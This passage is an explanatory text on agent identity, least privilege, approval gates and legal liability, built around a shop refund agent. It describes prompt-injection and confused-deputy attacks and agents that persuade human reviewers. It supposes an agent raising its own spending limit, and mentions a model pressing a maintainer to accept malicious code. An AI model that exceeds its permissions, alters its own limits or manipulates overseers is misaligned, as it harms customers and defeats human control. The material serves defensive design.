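ASKED BY     Customer 3381, signed in
CREDENTIAL   Read this customer's orders and payments
             Refund this customer's items, to the card used
             Expires after 15 minutes
APPROVED BY  Rule: up to $100 per customer in any 30 days
ACTION       issue_refund, order A-20417, item LAMP-02, $80
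RESULT       Payment P-7731, "paid"
```

The agent has its own account, so the shop can tell its payments from a clerk's. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends giving every agent a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically. It also recommends linking each identity to a person, department or supervising agent, and issuing all identities from one central system. Otherwise the shop may lose track of agents that are no longer used but can still reach its data.

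The customer asks for the refund, but the agent pays it on the shop's authority. In another job, the agent might act for one employee, such as when a clerk asks it to summarise files she is allowed to open. IMDA recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acted.

A *credential* is what a program presents to another system to get access. Many systems use OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens that permit certain actions for a limited time. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that MCP also relies on OAuth. The token in this example covers one customer's orders. If the model enters another customer's order number, the order system rejects the call, regardless of why the model made it. But if this customer has bought two lamps and the model picks the wrong one, the token doesn't prevent the mistake.

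A rule in code approves the refund because the customer has had no other refund in the past 30 days. For a $120 lamp, a clerk would approve the refund instead, and the record would show the clerk's name and the exact item and amount the clerk saw.

The layer writes this record from the calls it carries out. It could add the model's explanation of why it paid, but IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, such logs are meant to trace an action to the agent that performed it, and then to the person who delegated the permission.

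If the payment is wrong, a clerk can try to offset it, within the limits described earlier for compensating actions. The shop may also have to stop the agent. The agent has its own account, so an administrator can disable that account without interrupting the clerks' work. If an outdated policy file caused the error, a clerk can search the records for every other payment made by the same version of the agent.

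### Borrowed access and the confused deputy

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it log in with an employee's account. Suppose a shop clerk can refund up to $1,000, look up any customer and change delivery addresses. An agent using her account can do all of this, though its job requires only small refunds to one customer at a time. The log will record the agent's refunds under her name, and the shop can't block the agent's access to the account without also blocking hers.

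OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, includes "Identity & Privilege Abuse" among its ten main risks for agentic applications. It mentions cases where leaked credentials let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* adds that many agents inherit credentials from people or other systems, which makes it unclear who did what and helps attackers gain further access rights.

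A separate account doesn't solve the whole problem, because a person with less authority than the agent can mislead it into using its authority for them. Security engineers call a program misled in this way a *confused deputy*. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates source code into a runnable form, had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the compiler overwrote it.

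The same thing can happen in the shop if the agent is allowed to read every order. A customer writes, "Please also check my other order, A-20981", but that order belongs to someone else. Because the agent has access to all orders, the order system returns the stranger's name and address. Prompt injection can confuse a deputy in this way, but so can an honest mistake, such as a mistyped order number.

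One solution is for every request to carry the requester's authority as well as the agent's, so that the order system can check both. IMDA's similar rule of thumb is that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more permissions than they have. For example, if a clerk can't open the salary files, an agent working for her shouldn't be able to either.

This rule works well for looking up orders but not for issuing refunds. No customer has permission to issue refunds, so an agent limited to what the customer may do could never issue one. The shop has to use the customer's identity to decide which orders the agent can see, and its own policy to decide which payments the agent can make on them.

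Checking each file separately isn't enough when an agent combines information. A manager's agent might have access to both a list of absences and a project calendar, and a summary of the two could reveal that someone is seriously ill. Booth and colleagues ask how a system should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is authorised to see the resulting answer.

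### Giving an agent only what it needs

*Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its job requires. Someone can list the access the refund worker needs in advance because the steps are known. Making that list is harder for the agent that investigates the checkout fault, since its findings determine which systems it must check next. Booth and colleagues raise this as an open question.

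A workable compromise is to start such an agent with read access to the error logs and make it request anything further. An engineer can then grant access to one more system for an hour. IMDA similarly recommends permissions that are limited in scope and time, can't be passed on, and have an explicit procedure for getting more. Waiting for approval delays the work, and an engineer who gets 30 such requests a day may start granting them without reading them.

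According to TechRepublic, OWASP also introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. For example, two agents may both have permission to refund up to $100, but one pays whenever it judges that the policy applies, while the other pays only after a clerk has marked the complaint as valid. They are equivalent under least privilege, but the first has much more room to make a bad decision.

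IMDA notes that most current identity systems assume a single user with fixed permissions. They work poorly when an agent serves several people with different rights, or starts other agents that need only some of its access. If an orchestrator investigating the lamps can read all complaints and delivery records, the worker agent assigned to the courier should get only the delivery records. If developers can't pass on part of a permission, they may give every worker the orchestrator's full access.

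### A $100 limit in two places

The shop can write "never refund more than $100 per customer" in the agent's prompt, or it can have the payment service reject anything above that amount.

| What happens | Limit in the prompt | Limit in the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters $800 instead of $80 | The payment may go through | The service rejects it |
| A summary drops the rule from the context window | The model no longer knows the limit | No effect |
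| A customer claims that a manager approved $300 | The model may believe it | The service rejects it |
| The agent writes code that calls the payment service directly | Nothing stops the code | The service rejects it |
| The agent pays $80 for the wrong lamp | The limit doesn't apply | The limit doesn't apply |

IMDA likewise recommends using access controls to block an agent from calling a tool, rather than a prompt that tells it not to. It accepts that a model may work better where fixed rules cannot define the risk, such as in detecting harmful content. Mentioning the $100 limit in the prompt still helps, because it makes the agent less likely to promise a customer $300 and have the payment fail.

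The payment service must check a customer's monthly total and reserve the new payment in a single step, so that the next check includes it. Otherwise, simultaneous requests can exceed the limit. Suppose a customer sends separate complaints about two $80 lamps, and two copies of the agent handle them at the same moment. Each copy finds that she has received nothing this month and pays her $80, so she receives $160 even though both copies checked the limit.

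A limit per customer also doesn't cap the shop's total loss. An agent that misreads the policy could still pay $80 to each of 200 customers. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop the payments after 25 refunds, and a clerk would have to review them. An unusually bad batch of lamps would trigger the same limit, and some customers with valid complaints would have to wait.

IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, enforces such a total on the agent it uses for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists which employee records the agent may use and caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, and the agent sees only reference numbers. The cap alone wouldn't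 reveal that two employees had received each other's salaries, since the total would be the same. The account comes from a company that sells privacy technology and doesn't include the number of errors the controls have caught.

All of this assumes that the agent can't change the limits. If its account can edit the payment service's configuration, an agent that has trouble completing a refund might raise the limit to fix the problem. The permission to spend and the permission to change the spending rules should therefore belong to different accounts.

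### Approval gates and the people behind them

An *approval gate* holds a step until a person, or a rule in code, allows it. When the refund worker proposes $120 for a lamp, a clerk can accept or reject the proposal. The clerk needs the order, the complaint, any earlier refunds and the relevant line of the policy. Code should take these from the shop's records, because a summary by the agent could hide the agent's mistakes from the clerk, as it could from a policy checker.

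A persuasive summary can also mislead a clerk. OWASP's list, as described by Auth0, which sells login software, includes "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", where an agent's humanlike and persuasive manner leads people to take unsafe actions. An attacker who can plant text in a complaint could use the agent's request to persuade the clerk to approve an unsafe action. The approval has to cover only the item and amount displayed, so that the agent can't get approval for $120 and then pay $180.

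Having a person approve every action takes a lot of time. Suppose a company's agents carry out 2,000 actions a day, and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes nearly 17 hours, more than two people can do in an eight-hour day. If only the 5% that are costly or irreversible need approval, the same check takes 50 minutes. Even spending five minutes on each of those 100 actions would take half as long as quickly checking all 2,000.

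The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. If 100 of the 2,000 are risky and the sorting misses one in ten, ten risky actions go ahead every day without review. A rule based on the tool and the amount is fairly easy to get right for payments but works less well for emails, since the same tool sends both a delivery update and a promise of $500. Random checks can reveal some of what the sorting misses. If 1% of the 1,900 ungated actions are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. At 30 seconds each, 300 checks take two and a half hours.

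Dayos, an automation company that IMDA presents as an example, sorts its internal IT requests by scoring each type on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step.

| Share of requests | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Resetting a password | Act without an engineer, with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
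| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnose and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changing security settings | Nothing |

The shop's $80 refund is hard to judge by these standards because a mistake costs little, but the shop may not get the money back. IMDA also gives payments and outgoing messages as examples of irreversible actions that may need human approval, and the refund worker sends both without approval. The shop can defend this for small amounts because the payment service limits the loss, but only if its tests have shown a low enough error rate. Until they do, a clerk should approve the $80 refunds too.

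#### How carefully people review

Human approval helps only if the person approving notices mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 45%.

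Expertise helped, but even specialists with long experience often accepted wrong suggestions. Comparing a refund with an order is much easier than reading a mammogram, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many errors a clerk would miss. But they do show that the earlier cost calculation is a best case, because it assumes the clerk catches every error.

Approval habits also change as people get used to an agent. In Anthropic's data, experienced Claude Code users relied more on automatic approval than newer users but also interrupted more. They may have had well-founded trust and a better sense of when to step in, or they may have grown tired of approving actions. Determining which would require knowing how many harmful actions experienced and newer users each let through.

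IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change a proposal and how long they take. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything automatically or that the agent is good. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer who sees 100 proposals has a 13% chance of finding nothing to reject. A better test is to mix in some deliberately wrong refunds, with payment switched off, and count how many the clerks catch.

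Companies can also reduce the number of requests by letting people approve a kind of action in advance, but that approval may cover actions they didn't foresee. Tencent's programming agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, asks before it edits files, and that approval lasts for one session. Permission to run a command can be permanent. A developer might permanently allow a command that downloads documentation, and the agent might later propose a similar one that also writes a file to the computer. Tencent says CodeBuddy can recognise this and ask again. In the shop, "always approve refunds for broken lamps" would have the same weakness, because it covers lamps at any price and customers with any history.

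The shop must also decide what happens when nobody answers an approval request. IMDA recommends denying an action by default if the approval system fails or the supervisors can't be reached. This is usually right for refunds, since a late payment is easier to fix than a wrong one. The agent should then tell the customer that the refund is still waiting for approval.

### Limiting an agent before and after release

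A refund agent can start with access to orders and policies but no payment tool, like the read-only agents in Pan and colleagues' interviews. The clerks compare its proposed refunds with their own decisions, so the shop learns where the agent makes mistakes before the agent can issue any payments.

A *test environment* is a copy of the system where the agent can practise the payment as well. The copy needs separate credentials, or the agent may reach live data from it, as happened at PocketOS. Tests can also reveal unexpected problems. When Google and several Singapore government bodies tested agents that helped people apply for social assistance, the agents often included personal details that the application didn't need. According to IMDA, the agents' logged reasoning showed that they sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed they had to pass on everything they had been given.

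A *wrapper interface* is a small program between the agent and a more powerful system. A payment provider's own interface might allow new charges, refunds of any size and changes to the shop's bank account. The shop's wrapper would offer only `issue_refund` for whole items. For the social assistance form, a wrapper could accept only the form's fields. Developers have to maintain one more program, and a mistake in the wrapper affects every agent that uses it.

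With *staged release*, the shop increases the agent's scope as evidence builds up. It might begin with clerks approving every refund, then let the agent pay refunds of up to $20 without approval, and later raise the limit to $100. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed often released an agent to employees first, because mistakes had smaller consequences and more people could supervise it.

Agents that serve outside users need stricter limits. Stability Solutions, which sells blockchain software, gives its internal agents as much company information as possible. When it built an agent to answer questions from the public, it gave that agent a separate selection of data, and employees vet outsiders' messages before the agent receives them. The vetting should stop many planted instructions, but it takes too much labour for a shop with thousands of complaints to copy. The company expects to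 drop it as the agent improves.

### What current guidance asks for

Three documents come up often in discussions of agent permissions, and they differ greatly in what they ask of a company.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far published mostly questions in this area. Booth and colleagues wrote a draft concept paper for a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents, and invited comments until 2 April 2026. The standards it might use include OAuth for permissions, SPIFFE for giving programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM for creating and removing accounts across several systems. The project would cover agents inside companies but exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't help WorkOS keep out a stranger's agent. It is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples. Galluzzo (2026) reports over 600 formal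 responses in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session scheduled for 10 November 2026.

OWASP's list matches risks to incidents. For example, it uses EchoLeak to illustrate how an agent's goal can be hijacked. TechRepublic reports that OWASP also recommends strict input checks, least privilege and human oversight.

Singapore's framework contains the most detailed instructions. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, it appeared on 22 January 2026 and compliance is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

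On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agentic AI with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA warns of agents gaining more privileges than intended and of gaps in accountability. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the guidance advises starting with lower-risk tasks when releasing agents.

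| Source | Permissions | Human approval | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues for NIST | Ask how to apply least privilege to unpredictable tasks | Ask how to link an agent's identity to the person who approves | None, as a draft for comment |
| OWASP | Least privilege and least agency | Recommends human oversight | None |
| IMDA | Narrow, temporary and no greater than those of the authorising person | Recommends gates for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and audits of the reviewers | None, as voluntary guidance |

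A business that wants to start right away will find IMDA's framework the most useful, because it can turn the framework into settings and tests. None of the documents reports a measured reduction in wrong payments or leaked records. IMDA's examples come from the companies that built or use the systems. Dayos reports that its agent saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not how many requests the agent handled wrongly before or after the company introduced its tiers.

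Research has not yet filled this gap. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on governing agentic AI and classified only one as empirical, an interview-style study of practitioners' views. The rest were mainly conceptual or legal.

The lack of trials matters more for measures that depend on how people behave, such as whether a clerk notices a wrong refund or whether staff remove unused agents from a list in time. A company needs its own figures for these measures. Trials matter less for a payment service that rejects every refund above $100, because it will do so as long as its code is correct.

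### Who answers for a wrong refund

A company can't normally escape responsibility by blaming its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy didn't allow applications after the trip. The airline argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

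British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that a customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information. Still, the reasoning would apply easily to a refund agent that promises a customer $80 and doesn't pay. It is less helpful if the agent pays too much, since the shop then bears the loss.

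California has dealt with the airline's argument by statute. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has prevented a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Other defences remain, so a shop could still argue that its agent didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The person suing must still prove the claim, because AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation.

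The European Union's AI Act instead regulates certain uses in advance. It calls an organisation that uses an AI system a *deployer*. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

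These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent is probably not high-risk. The same software would be high-risk if the shop used it to rank job applicants, and the shop would then have to meet the full set of duties. The delay doesn't affect the shop's obligations to customers under consumer and contract law.

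#### Model developer, agent builder and shop

These rules make it hard for the shop to tell a customer that the agent alone was to blame. They give much less guidance on how the companies behind an agent should divide the loss. Suppose the agent refunds $80 to a stranger. The shop's policy file was unclear, the agent builder's payment tool accepted any order number, and the model did not follow an instruction to check the customer's name. The shop, the agent builder and the model developer could each have prevented the payment.

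AB 316 stops all three from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't divide liability among them. The law also had no clear definition of agentic AI by the end of 2025, according to a finding cited by Raji and Bashir. They found two main ways of discussing it: as a tool that pursues a goal, and as an agent acting for a principal. Under the first view, a court might look mainly for a defect in the product or carelessness in using it. Under the second, it might treat the shop more like an employer answering for a clerk, an analogy that at least one of the legal papers in their review explores.

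Contracts will settle many of these disputes. IMDA advises organisations to clarify each party's obligations, such as those on security and performance, and to reconsider a deployment if the contract leaves unacceptable gaps. It also recommends asking suppliers for logs of tool calls and access. Without these, the shop may be unable to show whether its own instruction or the builder's tool caused the payment. A small shop will often have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, so it may bear the loss even when the vendor was mostly at fault.

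A contract doesn't help people who never signed one, such as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code or the Australian government agency in the Medicare case. Neither had an agreement with the test's operator or the model's developer. If the shop's agent overloads a courier's website or copies data from it, the courier can claim against the shop and perhaps against the other two companies. Courts have barely tested which of them the courier could hold liable, or what it would have to prove about model behaviour that even the developer can't fully explain.
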